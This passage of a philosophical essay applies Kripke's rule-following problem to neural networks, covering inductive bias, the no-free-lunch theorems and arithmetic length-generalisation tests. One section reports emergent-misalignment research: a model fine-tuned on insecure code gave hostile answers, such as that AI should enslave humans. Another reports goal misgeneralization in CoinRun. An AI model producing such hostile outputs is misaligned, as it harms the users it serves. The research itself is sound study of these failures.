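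1. Nothing can realise two incompatible rules at the same time and in the same respect.
2. A device's physical properties can't exclude all the rules that are incompatible with the intended one.
3. So if physical properties alone made a device realise a rule, they would make it realise incompatible rules as well.
4. That is impossible, so no device realises a mathematical rule through its physical properties alone.

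He adds that people do follow definite mathematical rules, and concludes that people have abilities beyond anything merely physical.

The third step looks doubtful, because the wire can fail to exclude quidentity without realising it. The wire might instead realise a finite rule, which returns each number from 0 to 10 and has no other cases, and neither of the infinite rules. In that case there is no contradiction to escape. The conclusion about people is weaker still, because Kripke's sceptic denies that any fact makes someone follow addition rather than a rival. Calling the fact non-physical doesn't explain how it picks out addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kripke considered a similar proposal, that meaning addition is a basic state which nothing else explains, and called it "desperate".

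Even a finite rule depends on what the physical states stand for. Consider a gate whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. It is an AND gate if high voltage stands for 1, but an OR gate if low voltage stands for 1, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. The gate has only four possible inputs, so this ambiguity has nothing to do with infinity. Stabler's definition allows either scheme, so the gate computes AND under one and OR under the other. The wire's silence can also be interpreted in two ways. If silence stands for 0, the wire gives the quidentity of every number. If silence means that the wire gave no answer, the answers it does give fit identity and quidentity equally well.

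Burgess mentions one reply that Kripke never answered in the material Burgess had. Followers of David Lewis hold that some distinctions exist in nature, whatever people think. Burgess compares them to the planes along which a crystal splits. A jeweller taps a small part of the surface, and the crystal splits along a plane that extends far beyond the tap. Similarly, finitely many answers might be enough to pick out multiplication, because reality contains a division there and none at nultiplication. Burgess's only response is an "incredulous stare". The reply also wouldn't help with the 32-bit circuit, because ordinary addition and clock addition both seem perfectly natural, and the bank and the fingerprinting program need different ones.

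### 10^5000 inputs

A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. Software divides the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network uses its weights to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software adds one token to the text. This repeats until the output is complete. With *deterministic decoding*, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

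The weights and the software then settle exactly one output for every input that the network accepts. "Software" here has to include details as small as the order in which numbers are added, because computers round as they calculate, and a different order can change a score slightly and reverse a near tie. But if the software picks tokens at random according to their scores, the weights settle only how probable each output is.

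Suppose that the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and that a question can have up to 1,000 of them. There are 10^5 choices for each of the 1,000 places, so the number of questions of full length is

(10^5)^1000 = 10^5000

Shorter questions add only about one in 100,000 to this total. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each atom were a computer that had tested a billion billion questions per second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested about 4 × 10^115. That is such a small fraction of 10^5000 that the number left to test would be practically unchanged.

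Yet every one of these outputs is as definite as the output for 68 + 57, whereas Kripke said that a person has no such definite response to very long sums. The network has a disposition for every question it accepts, as the woman does for her 144 questions about the clock, although she, unlike the network, could go through all of hers in an afternoon.

Almost all of the 10^5000 questions are gibberish, but some are sums. If each digit, plus sign and equals sign takes one token, the longest sums of two equally long numbers have 499 digits in each number. Even if the network correctly answers every sum it accepts, its outputs fit both addition and a quus-like rule that gives 5 for any sum too long for the network, so Kripke's objection about finite machines applies in full.

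His objection about programs on paper applies to the weights too. Engineers store them in a file as a long string of 0s and 1s, and programs that read the string in different standard formats will get different lists of numbers. The file alone therefore doesn't settle any outputs, but the file, the software and a processor together do. The processor's circuits change from one voltage to another, so it doesn't interpret its instructions as a pupil interprets an order. The sceptic can still reinterpret the outputs, but he can't change what they will be.

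Breakage is a little different for a network than for a person. Suppose a stray particle flips one bit in the computer's memory, and the network then outputs 5 for 68 + 57. Engineers can run an undamaged copy, get 125, and conclude that something went wrong without knowing what the network is for. In Burgess's terms, the computer malfunctioned as an implementation of these particular weights.

But suppose the undamaged copy also outputs 5. Then the hardware has worked correctly, although anyone who wanted an adder can reasonably complain. *On malfunctioning software* says that an artefact malfunctions in one sense when it does not or cannot do what it is supposed to do, and that whether software is like other artefacts in this respect depends on how abstractly we describe it. The network did what it was supposed to do if we describe it as a calculation with certain weights, but it failed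 if we describe it as an adder. Likewise, a person who slips in applying her own method has miscalculated, whereas someone who has misremembered 8 + 7 has not.

### Making the network larger

Whether the network settles an output for sums with 500 digits depends on why it has a length limit. Some networks store a separate list of numbers for each position in the text, which lets the calculation reflect the order of the tokens. If there are only 1,000 lists, the network has none for position 1,001. Engineers would need to add one, and different choices might lead to different outputs. This is very similar to Kripke's example of the enlarged brain, which surgeons could enlarge in many ways.

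Other networks calculate each position's numbers from a formula that works for any position. As long as the computer has enough memory, engineers can give such a network a longer question, with the same weights, and see what it outputs. This is an advantage over the woman, since nobody can give her an extra four centuries to find out what she would say.

Even so, the result may not support the claim that the network adds. If it outputs 5 for a 500-digit sum, one engineer might say that the longer text has revealed what the network was computing all along, while another might say that it has interfered with the network's ability to add. They agree about the weights and the output, and another run would not settle their disagreement. The engineers will also run out of memory at some length, whichever kind of network they have.

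### Who decides that 5 is wrong?

Ramos-Díaz thinks that the rule for a physical machine must come partly from outside the machine, sometimes from its designers' intentions and sometimes from its users' practices.

A calculator's designers decide both what it should compute and how. Their circuit diagram shows what should happen at every step, so a technician can find a fault by comparing the diagram with the actual circuit. The engineers who train a network decide only what it should compute. They write the software and choose the examples, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes the resulting procedure. If the engineers wanted addition, they can say that 5 is the wrong output for 68 + 57, but they can't point to the step where the network departed from the design, because the design doesn't specify the steps. A network that reached 125 by a method no human has ever used would meet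 their requirements.

The makers of a general language model never had a particular output in mind for most questions. They may have wanted it to be accurate, which is enough to determine the intended output for sums. For a question about whether something counts as a table, "accurate" presumably means consistent with how English speakers use the word, so the makers are relying on a standard that other people supply. Kripke's sceptic can also ask what makes it the case that the makers wanted addition, since they too have added only finitely many numbers.

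Philosophers disagree about what role a language model's designers play in any meaning its words have. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful and true or false, and that their reference comes from the designers' intentions. On Koch's (2025) causal account in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, a name in the output refers to someone because it traces back to people who used the name in the training texts. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, think that designers shouldn't supply the meaning at all, and that a machine should learn its symbols by interacting with a community that uses them.

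Another possible source is the training objective, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. For a question x with the right answer y, a common choice is

loss = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to y. The loss is 0 if the network is certain of the right answer, and grows as the probability falls. Training reduces the average over all the examples. If those all fit both plus and quus, the objective can't show that either 125 or 5 is the wrong output for 68 + 57.

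One might reply that the objective is more than a list of scores, since its formula also applies to new cases. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) consider a similar suggestion, that the objective resembles a disposition. They ask, as the sceptic does, why it is a disposition to add and not to quadd. The formula also needs a right answer y before it can score anything, and someone has to supply that answer for each new sum. If a program that adds supplies it, the standard comes from that program and from whoever chose it.

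When a model is trained on ordinary text, the training objective can even conflict with arithmetic. Suppose 60% of the training texts containing "68 + 57 =" continue with 124, because their writers copied a mistake. The network would then minimize its average loss on these texts by giving 124 a probability of 60%. Most people would say that it had learned a common error, not that 124 had become correct.

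The remaining possibility is that the users settle which function a network computes. One office might use a network for sums and another might use it for telling the time, so the output 2 for "9 + 5" would be wrong in the first office and right in the second. Correctness would then depend on use, but it could still be definite within each office. However, the sceptic can ask the users the same question they asked the makers.

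### A community that corrects

In his own answer, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, Kripke accepts the sceptic's claim that no fact about the woman, considered by herself, makes it true that she means addition. He asks instead when other people may properly say that she does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may say it if they observe, in enough cases, that her answers agree with theirs. A teacher does this when she decides that a child has learned to add. If the child later starts giving 5 as the answer to new problems, the teacher will withdraw that judgment.

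On Kripke's view, people have a practice of checking and correcting each other, and they mostly agree about the results. He doesn't think the practice must contain an answer to every sum. He rejects the theory, easily confused with his own, that the right answer is whatever the community would give. That theory would face the infinity objection again. A community can do more than one person, since a team could add two three-billion-digit numbers in relays over several generations. But some sums would take longer than any community could last, and a whole community could make a mistake.

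This helps explain why we confidently say that the woman can add, although she will never meet most sums. It is less satisfying as an account of what makes the answer to a three-billion-digit sum correct *for her*. Kripke explains when people may say that she means addition, but he offers no fact about her that connects her with that sum, and on his view no such fact exists.

If the community's test is agreement in enough cases, it seems a network could pass it as well as a child does. Kripke says we can even call Robinson Crusoe a rule-follower on his island, provided we apply our own community's criteria to him. Nothing obvious stops people from doing the same for a network that gets ten thousand sums right.

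But Barman and colleagues see an important difference. An ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test is measured only against a benchmark, which they describe as a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases. This describes a test fairly but omits what happens around it. Users complain about wrong answers, and developers may retrain the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare a model's outputs, and training changes the weights to favour the kind they prefer.

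*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Reto Gubelmann concludes from this that language models take part in some practices with norms, and so have meaning in Wittgenstein's sense. The paper disagrees, distinguishing taking part in a practice from being used by people within it. It holds that a participant must be able to give and ask for reasons, make commitments and take responsibility for them, and that only a conscious agent can do this.

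Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on consciousness. When a person uses a language model, only the person enforces correctness, and only people are accountable for the result. Fenoglio thinks a more capable model wouldn't change this, because taking part means having a position among others who can challenge and sanction one another, not having an ability that a test could detect. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

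Both arguments require more than Kripke did. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom using language means keeping track of what people have committed themselves to. Children meet this standard in a way that present models don't. When a child says that 68 + 57 is 5, her teacher asks how she got it, and she is expected to remember the correction. A model may produce an explanation and a better answer when a user objects, but its weights stay the same unless someone trains it again. Whether this difference matters depends on what we mean by "follow". Someone who only wants to know whether the network's answers agree with ours can ignore it.

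Researchers can also test how well models learn from correction. In *Reading the Room*, Liu and Nalisnick (2026) placed language-model agents in a simulated community whose members debate. Made-up norms governed who could join the debate, so the agents had to work out which norms the community enforced and couldn't rely on ones from training. How well they did depended heavily on the style of the norm and on the model. When other members also had odd habits that nobody enforced, the agents copied the habits along with the norm, even when the experimenters explicitly penalised needless imitation.

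This resembles the difficulty Wittgenstein's teacher had with her pupil. The behaviour the agents observed fitted both "do what the community requires" and "do everything that its members do", and they acted on the second. The experiment counts against the idea that these agents can pick up a community's rules just by being among people or other agents. It doesn't show that they stood outside the practice, since a pupil who learns the rules badly is still taking part in it.

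Whether 5 is the wrong output is a narrower question, and the answer may not depend on whether the network takes part in anything. A thermometer that reads 30 °C in a freezer is wrong, although it has no commitments and nobody asks it for reasons. People judge the thermometer by their standard for temperatures, and they can judge a network by their standard for sums in the same way. But whether a network trained only on small sums meets that standard depends on the weights that training happened to produce.

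## Why does a learner extend its examples one way rather than another?

When a network has been trained to match its examples, a vast number of other weight settings would usually match them too, and many of those would give different outputs on new inputs. Clock addition is small enough that we can count the possibilities a set of examples leaves open.

### 101 blank squares

A complete table of clock addition has 144 squares, one for each pair of hours. Suppose a learner sees the answers in 43 of them. The other 101 squares are blank, and each could hold any of 12 hours, so the number of ways to complete the table is

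12^101 ≈ 10^109

All these tables agree with the 43 examples, but only one of them is clock addition. Each further example divides the number of matching tables by 12. Even after seeing the other 143 squares, a learner still has 12 possible answers for 11 + 8, including the sceptic's 5.

Neural networks are very flexible. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe work in which networks memorised randomly assigned labels for millions of data points. A network that can do that could also store a very strange table, so if it fills in the blanks sensibly, something other than a limit on what it can represent must lead it to do so.

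### No free lunch

The "no-free-lunch" theorems show that, in one precise sense, no method of filling in blanks is better than all the others for every possible right table.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which someone eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and predicts beforehand whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories of tasty and not tasty bowls. A learning algorithm here is any rule that makes a prediction from the record so far, and there are 128 of them. Each one gets all three predictions right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one. This holds both for a rule that predicts tomorrow will be like today and for a rule that predicts the opposite.

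The clock table works the same way. Averaged over all 12^101 possible completions, any way of filling in the 101 blanks gets a twelfth of them right, or about 8.4. Filling them in by clock addition does no better on this average than writing 5 in every blank.

Wolpert (1996) proved a much more general result in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely speaking, if any two algorithms are compared, each has the lower expected error for as many target functions as the other. This holds even if one is cross-validation, which tests several candidates on examples held back from training and picks the best, and the other is "anti-cross-validation", which picks the worst.

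The result depends on how we measure error and how we take the average. We count errors only on inputs outside the training examples. Wolpert later explained in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that he wanted to set aside a learner's ability to reproduce what it has already seen.

Answers also have to be scored as right or wrong, with no credit for a near miss. Suppose instead that we treat the hours as ordinary numbers and score a learner by the square of its distance from the right answer. If all 12 answers are equally likely, a learner that always answers 6.5 has an average squared error of 11.9, and one that always answers 12 has an average of 42.2. So some algorithms do beat others under this scoring, as Wolpert noted. But the first learner does better only because it stays near the middle, which it could do without looking at any examples.

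Finally, the average gives every possible function the same weight, and critics attack this assumption. Among the tables that fit the 43 examples, exactly a twelfth have 2 in the square for 9 + 5, a twelfth have 3, and so on. If all the tables are equally likely, the learner learns nothing about 9 + 5 from seeing that 9 + 4 is 1 and 9 + 6 is 3. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes this criticism, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that weighting every function equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

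It also gives nearly all the weight to functions without any pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) cites a standard bound on how many strings of 0s and 1s a program can compress. At most about one in 500,000 has a description at least 20 digits shorter than itself. Rules that people teach each other are very unusual by this standard; clock addition, for example, takes one line to state.

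Even granting the criticism, a learner can't do well on new cases by relying on examples alone. It also needs an inductive bias, which is whatever in the learner, apart from its examples, makes it extend them one way rather than another. Wolpert writes in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that anyone who uses such a learner in the real world is implicitly making an assumption about the physical universe.

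Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that engineers often make this assumption openly, by giving the algorithm a limited set of candidates along with the data. Suppose they tell a learner that the answer on the clock is always ax + by + c, counting round the dial, where x and y are the two hours and a, b and c are fixed whole numbers from 0 to 11. There are only 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 candidates, and three examples are enough to choose between them: 12 + 12 = 12 shows that c is 0, 1 + 12 = 1 shows that a is 1, and 12 + 1 = 1 shows that b is 1. The learner will fill in the other 141 squares correctly, but it could never learn the sceptic's table with its single odd square, even if shown all 144 answers.

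The theorems assume there is a target function and concern how well a learner will find it, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks what makes one function the target.

### Where a network's bias comes from

Engineers bias a neural network through several decisions they make for other reasons, often without knowing the effects, rather than by giving it a list of 1,728 candidates.

How a learner extends its examples depends partly on how its inputs are represented. If a network receives the twelve hours as twelve unrelated symbols, it has to learn from examples that 3 comes between 2 and 4. If it receives them as points on a circle, it has that information from the start. Millière and Buckner describe a less helpful representation. The language model GPT-3 received "940" as a single token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". A child who saw numbers split up like this would have trouble learning to add in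 columns. Labels that tell a network which digits belong in the same column help it with longer sums, and Barman and colleagues think this bias accounts for most of the improvement.

A network's architecture, or the way its calculations are connected, also affects how it extends its examples. *Neural Redshift* (2024) examined networks with random weights and found that common architectures favour some functions even before training. Part of the reason is the activation function, a simple operation that the network applies to each intermediate result. A popular one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and Jiang (2025) used a computer search to find alternatives suited to particular tasks. For images, the search produced activation functions almost identical to the usual ones, but for several other kinds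 of task it found ones that made the network favour more complex functions and perform better.

One of those kinds was the small algorithmic problems on which a network learns its examples long before it can handle new cases. The usual example is addition on a clock with more than twelve hours. So a bias toward simple functions, as researchers measure it, doesn't always help a network find a rule that people consider simple.

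According to *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), transformers, the architecture behind most language models, tend to learn functions with low sensitivity, meaning that changing one token of the input rarely changes the output. They have trouble with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, because changing any digit changes the answer. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a finding that this bias toward low sensitivity can be strong enough to stop transformers from learning certain functions from noisy examples.

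The training procedure also affects how a network extends its examples. The usual procedure is stochastic gradient descent, which starts from random weights and corrects them using a few examples at a time. *Sometimes less is more* cites work from 2019 in which networks trained this way first learned something close to a linear function and then more complex ones. If the simple function already fits all the examples, there is no error left to correct, so the network does not move on to a more complex one.

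### Measuring the taste for simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied this preference in a case small enough to analyse. Their networks took seven binary digits as input and gave one as output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a column of 128 zeros and ones, one output for each input. There are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible columns. They measured a column's complexity with a method like those used in compression software, so a column full of repeated patterns got a low score.

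They began with an untrained network, setting its weights at random 100 million times and recording which function it computed each time. The network computed some simple functions again and again. If all functions had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice.

Next they trained networks from 1,000 different sets of random weights on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training examples. A learner that chose one of these at random would get about half of the unseen inputs right. The trained networks did far better than that when the target function was simple, and poorly when it was very complex.

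*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already found the preference for simple functions in similar networks. But that study had no way to vary the strength of the preference, so something else might have explained the networks' success. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. Networks with the weaker preference made significantly more mistakes on simple targets, although they had the same architecture and number of examples.

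Even the weaker preference was enormous by ordinary standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that those networks were 10^25 times more likely to start out computing one of the simplest functions than an average one. This still wasn't enough, because there are so many complex functions. If K is a function's complexity in binary digits, the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the networks that generalised well, the probability of any particular function fell at about the same rate:

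P(f) ∝ 2^(−K)

The two effects cancel, so the network is about as likely to start with a simple function as with a complex one. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 would together be about a thousand times more likely than functions of complexity 50.

Examples enter the calculation in a surprisingly limited way. If we choose weights at random and keep only those that fit a set of examples S, then

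P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 if it doesn't.

The examples rule out some functions, but they don't change the odds between any two that remain. If plus and quus both fit, and the extra clause in quus adds 20 binary digits to its complexity, then a network with this preference would be about a million times more likely to compute plus than quus, both before and after it saw any sums. Gradient descent doesn't choose weights at random, but Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that it reaches particular functions with roughly the same probabilities as random choice would.

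These results may not carry over to large language models. The same pattern appeared when Mingard and colleagues trained small networks on images of digits and everyday objects, but those systems were too big for the full calculation. The researchers suspect that models such as GPT-4 owe much of their success to other biases, which come from the training procedure. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* reports that sensitivity, the standard measure of simplicity for transformers, doesn't fully account for the behaviour of GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa, whose outputs depend on only a small part of the input.

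### Simple in which language?

Quus looks more complicated than plus because we need an extra clause to define it. Someone whose language had a short word for quus but none for plus might find plus more complicated.

The usual way to make simplicity less arbitrary is to measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. This length depends on the programming language, but a well-known theorem shows that for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs differ by at most a fixed amount, however complicated the thing is.

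The fixed amount matters little when comparing a short novel with a page of random letters, but it could easily exceed the difference between plus and quus, whose programs differ by only a few dozen digits. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that one could choose a programming language to match any measure of simplicity on finite data. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) adds that applying the theorem to people only moves the arbitrary choice elsewhere, because the result also depends on how the mind encodes the things it compares.

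Like a language, a network's design makes some functions easy to reach and others hard. But the claim that a network learns the simplest function can be empty. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), any method of prediction favours functions that are simple by *some* measure of description length. A network that reliably learned quus would also be learning the simplest function, by a measure on which quus is simple. Mingard and colleagues avoid this problem because they fixed their measure of complexity independently, and the networks could have failed to favour functions that are simple by that measure.

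*Cognitive Thermometers* found that a set of meanings had nearly the same order of difficulty for transformers as for LSTMs, an older kind of network. It concludes that the difficulty belongs to the meanings themselves and not to one type of learner. I think agreement between two designs, both made by people, is too weak to establish that, but it at least counts against the idea that simplicity is whatever a particular network finds easy.

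### What would simplicity be evidence of?

People also favour simple explanations. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, participants saw a cloud of points and judged which of two shapes it came from. When the evidence was weak, they often chose a dot, the simpler shape, even though the points lay closer to a line. Similarly, according to one reply to the infinity objection, the woman means the simplest function that fits her dispositions.

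Kripke's main objection to appealing to simplicity is that it helps us choose between hypotheses only if we know what they are hypotheses about. Physicists can't see electrons, so they accept the simplest theory that explains what they can see. A being that could observe electrons directly wouldn't need to consider simplicity. The sceptic puts us in that being's position by letting us examine every fact about the woman. If none of those facts makes it true that she means plus, there is no fact for the simpler hypothesis to describe. Kripke also mentions that a Martian might find quus simpler, but he doesn't rely on this.

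This works well against someone who treats simplicity as *evidence* of what she means. David Lewis gave a different role to the natural distinctions that Burgess compares to the planes of a crystal. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he ranked properties by how natural they are. The properties of fundamental physics are the most natural, and the longer the definition another property needs in terms of them, the less natural it is. Green is therefore more natural than grue. Lewis held that the correct interpretation of a person best combines fit with her behaviour and the naturalness of the meanings it attributes to her. Someone who adds, unlike someone who quadds, goes on in the same way at every step.

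On Lewis's view, naturalness is part of what makes it true that the woman means plus, not a clue to some further fact about her, so Kripke's point about electrons doesn't apply. The proposal also deals with the problem of language, because the definitions have to start from the properties that are in fact fundamental. And it allows for mistakes. If she answers 143 of the clock sums correctly and says 6 for 11 + 8, clock addition may still be the best interpretation, since a rule with one odd exception fits her behaviour slightly better but is much less natural.

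Lewis's proposal requires us to accept that the world contains these distinctions in naturalness and that they help determine what people mean. It isn't obvious how facts about fundamental physics make one function on numbers more natural than another. The proposal also leaves open how much naturalness should count against fit. If a learner gets a third of the clock sums wrong in a regular way, we need to know this to tell whether she is making mistakes in addition or correctly following a different rule.

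A network's inductive bias can't determine which completion is correct, as naturalness does for Lewis. Suppose engineers train two networks with different biases on the same 43 clock sums. One completes the table by clock addition, and the other fills it in strangely. Their biases explain why they differ. But if a learner's bias also determined which completion was correct for it, the strange table would be correct for the second network, and neither network could be wrong about a blank square when its answer followed from its bias. There would then be no difference between the rule a learner has acquired and the rule it ought to have acquired. Lewis keeps that difference because naturalness is the same for every learner.

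The bias people share still matters, because it probably explains why nearly every child who has seen a few dozen sums answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57, and why Wittgenstein's pupil seems so odd to us. Without it, teachers could not teach addition by example.

### Learning in the limit

All of this concerns a learner with a fixed set of examples. Perhaps the sceptic's advantage would disappear if the examples kept coming.

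In *learning in the limit*, a learner sees one example after another and may change its hypothesis at any time. It succeeds if it eventually reaches the right hypothesis and never changes it again. Suppose its candidates are, in order, plus, quus with a threshold of 1, quus with a threshold of 2, and so on, and it always adopts the first one that fits every example so far. If the examples come from plus, it starts with plus and never changes. If they come from quus with a threshold of 1,000, it keeps plus until it sees a sum that includes a larger number and has the answer 5. It may then revise its threshold a few times, but it will settle on 1,000 as long as every sum turns up sooner or later.

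A learner can find the right rule among infinitely many even though it has seen only finitely many examples at any point. However, it can't determine when it has found the rule. A learner that outputs "plus" after a million sums would output the same if the threshold were two million.

Barman and colleagues discuss the special case of a learner testing a statement about all numbers. The learner assumes the statement is true and changes its mind once, if it meets a counterexample. They think this doesn't answer Kripke, because it assumes the words in the statement keep the same meaning as the learner checks more numbers. If the sceptic is right, nothing guarantees that. When the learner reaches 1,000 + 1 and checks whether the answer agrees with "plus", the sceptic will ask what "plus" has meant in its hypothesis all along.

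They also prove that learning with a single change of mind is impossible under certain conditions. One condition is that, after training, the learner assigns about equal probability to any two possibilities outside the training distribution. This proof seems less damaging than their first objection, because that condition resembles the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems. A network with a strong bias doesn't treat all unfamiliar possibilities alike, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The first objection still stands, because it doesn't depend on probabilities.

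### The coin and the end of the level

Engineers often find that a network has learned a sensible rule other than the one they intended, so a bias against contrived rules like the sceptic's would not solve the whole problem.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the networks still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened much less often when the coin had been somewhere else in even a few per cent of the training levels.

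"Go to the end" is a simple rule, so complexity can't be what makes it quus-like. It is probably easier for a network to learn than "get the coin", since the direction never changes and the network doesn't have to recognise anything. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should expect this, because when a problem is hard, a very simple solution that works on the examples probably depends on some superficial feature that won't be reliable elsewhere. Lewis's proposal doesn't obviously favour the coin either. The only reason to say that the network went wrong is that its designers wanted it to get the coin, and nothing in the training levels showed that they did.

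### From insecure code to bad advice

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text before it is trained on a narrow task, so its bias includes whatever that earlier training left in its weights. Betley and colleagues showed how much this can matter in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains a security flaw that it doesn't mention. They then asked the model about other subjects. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

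The examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user". To separate these rules, the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. Writing it was now helpful, and this copy gave almost no hostile answers. Only the requests had changed, so the difference must have come from what they implied about the code. Even in the first copy, about 80% of the answers to the selected questions were not hostile, which suggests a mixture of tendencies rather than a single rule that the model followed everywhere.

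Later work found the same effect with other models and subjects. A version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates as high as 50%. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of up to 40% in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips about extreme sports. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the effect even in a model with half a billion weights.

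Soligo and colleagues then asked why models learn the broad rule when the narrow one would do. They trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine by adding a penalty for any change in its answers on other subjects. The model could therefore learn the narrow rule, but the broad rule fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights, and random disturbances to the weights damaged it less. When they dropped the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted back to giving bad advice in general.

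"Give bad advice, but only about medicine" has an extra clause, just as quus does. The engineers in this experiment would have needed the model to learn the rule with that clause, but its bias led it to the rule without it. A preference for rules without exceptions is very useful for getting a network to learn plus, but it doesn't help when the intended rule has an extra clause.

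## Do trained networks carry a rule beyond the lengths they were trained on?

If a network has only seen sums of up to 20 digits, engineers can test it on sums of 25 digits. Researchers call success on inputs longer than any in training *length generalisation*. Addition is a good test of it because a computer can check every answer and the rule stays the same as the numbers get longer. The 200 cases that the woman uses to work a single column are enough for any number of columns.

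A network that has learned a general method of addition should be only slightly less accurate on 22-digit sums than on 20-digit ones, while one that has learned a method specific to short sums should start to fail soon after 20 digits. But longer sums also put digits in positions that were always empty in training, so a network might fail to line the digits up even if it could add them. Barman and colleagues, who ran several tests of this kind, acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate the two problems.

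### A few extra digits

Six small language models were each trained further on 50,000 sums. Each was then tested on new sums within the training range, sums with numbers one or two digits longer, and sums with numbers three or four digits longer. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

In the plain version, the network read the sum as ordinary text and had to write the answer immediately, without any working. The researchers also tried giving the networks some help. The smallest three got a version with columns, which could look up the digits of both numbers column by column and produced its answer from the right. The larger three got extra numerical information alongside the text, and during training they also had to predict such things as the carries. One network, Qwen3-0.6B, had a further version with labels that marked each digit's column. The scores are percentages:

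| Network | Longest training number | Within range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, plain | 6 digits | 30.2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 small, columns | 6 | 99.5 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| OPT-125M, plain | 6 | 36.4 | 0 | 0 |
| OPT-125M, columns | 6 | 100 | 59.0 | 1.5 |
| SmolLM-135M, plain | 6 | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0 |
| SmolLM-135M, columns | 6 | 99.3 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain | 15 | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
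| Llama-3.2-1B, extra information | 15 | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain | 20 | 76.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, extra information | 20 | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, column labels | 20 | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B, plain | 30 | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie-7B, extra information | 30 | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

The plain versions of GPT-2 and OPT-125M hadn't learned to add even at the lengths they were trained on, so their scores of zero are weak evidence about whether networks carry a rule beyond those lengths. Lucie-7B is a better case, since it got nearly everything right up to 30 digits and almost everything wrong at 33 and 34.

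Occasional slips can't explain this drop in accuracy. If Lucie had the same small chance of a slip at every digit, it should have got about 97% of the 34-digit sums right, even if the average sum in its training range was only half the maximum length. But it got only about 2% of the longest group right. The labelled version of Qwen3-0.6B did much better than the plain one, but its accuracy also fell faster than a constant slip rate would predict. On the same assumption, it should have scored about 80% at 24 digits, but it scored 34%.

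These scores don't show how the networks failed, because a 34-digit answer with one wrong digit counts the same as a string of nonsense. If most of a network's wrong answers were nearly right, one might say that it was adding badly. If it had ignored the extra digits every time, its answers would have been correct for a different rule, like those of the man who stops after a fixed number of columns.

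### With the rule in the prompt

A network may do better if someone tells it the rule. Barman and colleagues gave larger language models a written procedure for addition and 100 sums at each length from 5 to 35 digits. The procedure is essentially the woman's method, except that the model removes each pair of digits after using them. The models had to write down the state of the calculation after each step and then give the sum.

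The test is whether a model can keep applying a procedure as the number of repetitions grows. Nobody had trained these models specially for it, so we can't say that 35 digits is just past the end of a known training range, as 31 was for Lucie.

Qwen3-32B fell from 90% at five digits to 39% at 35. Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than twice as many weights, fell from 82% to 0. The smaller models were below 5% by 25 digits. We can compare the first two with what steady slips would produce. Since 35 digits is seven times as many as five, a model with a constant and independent chance of error at each digit should score

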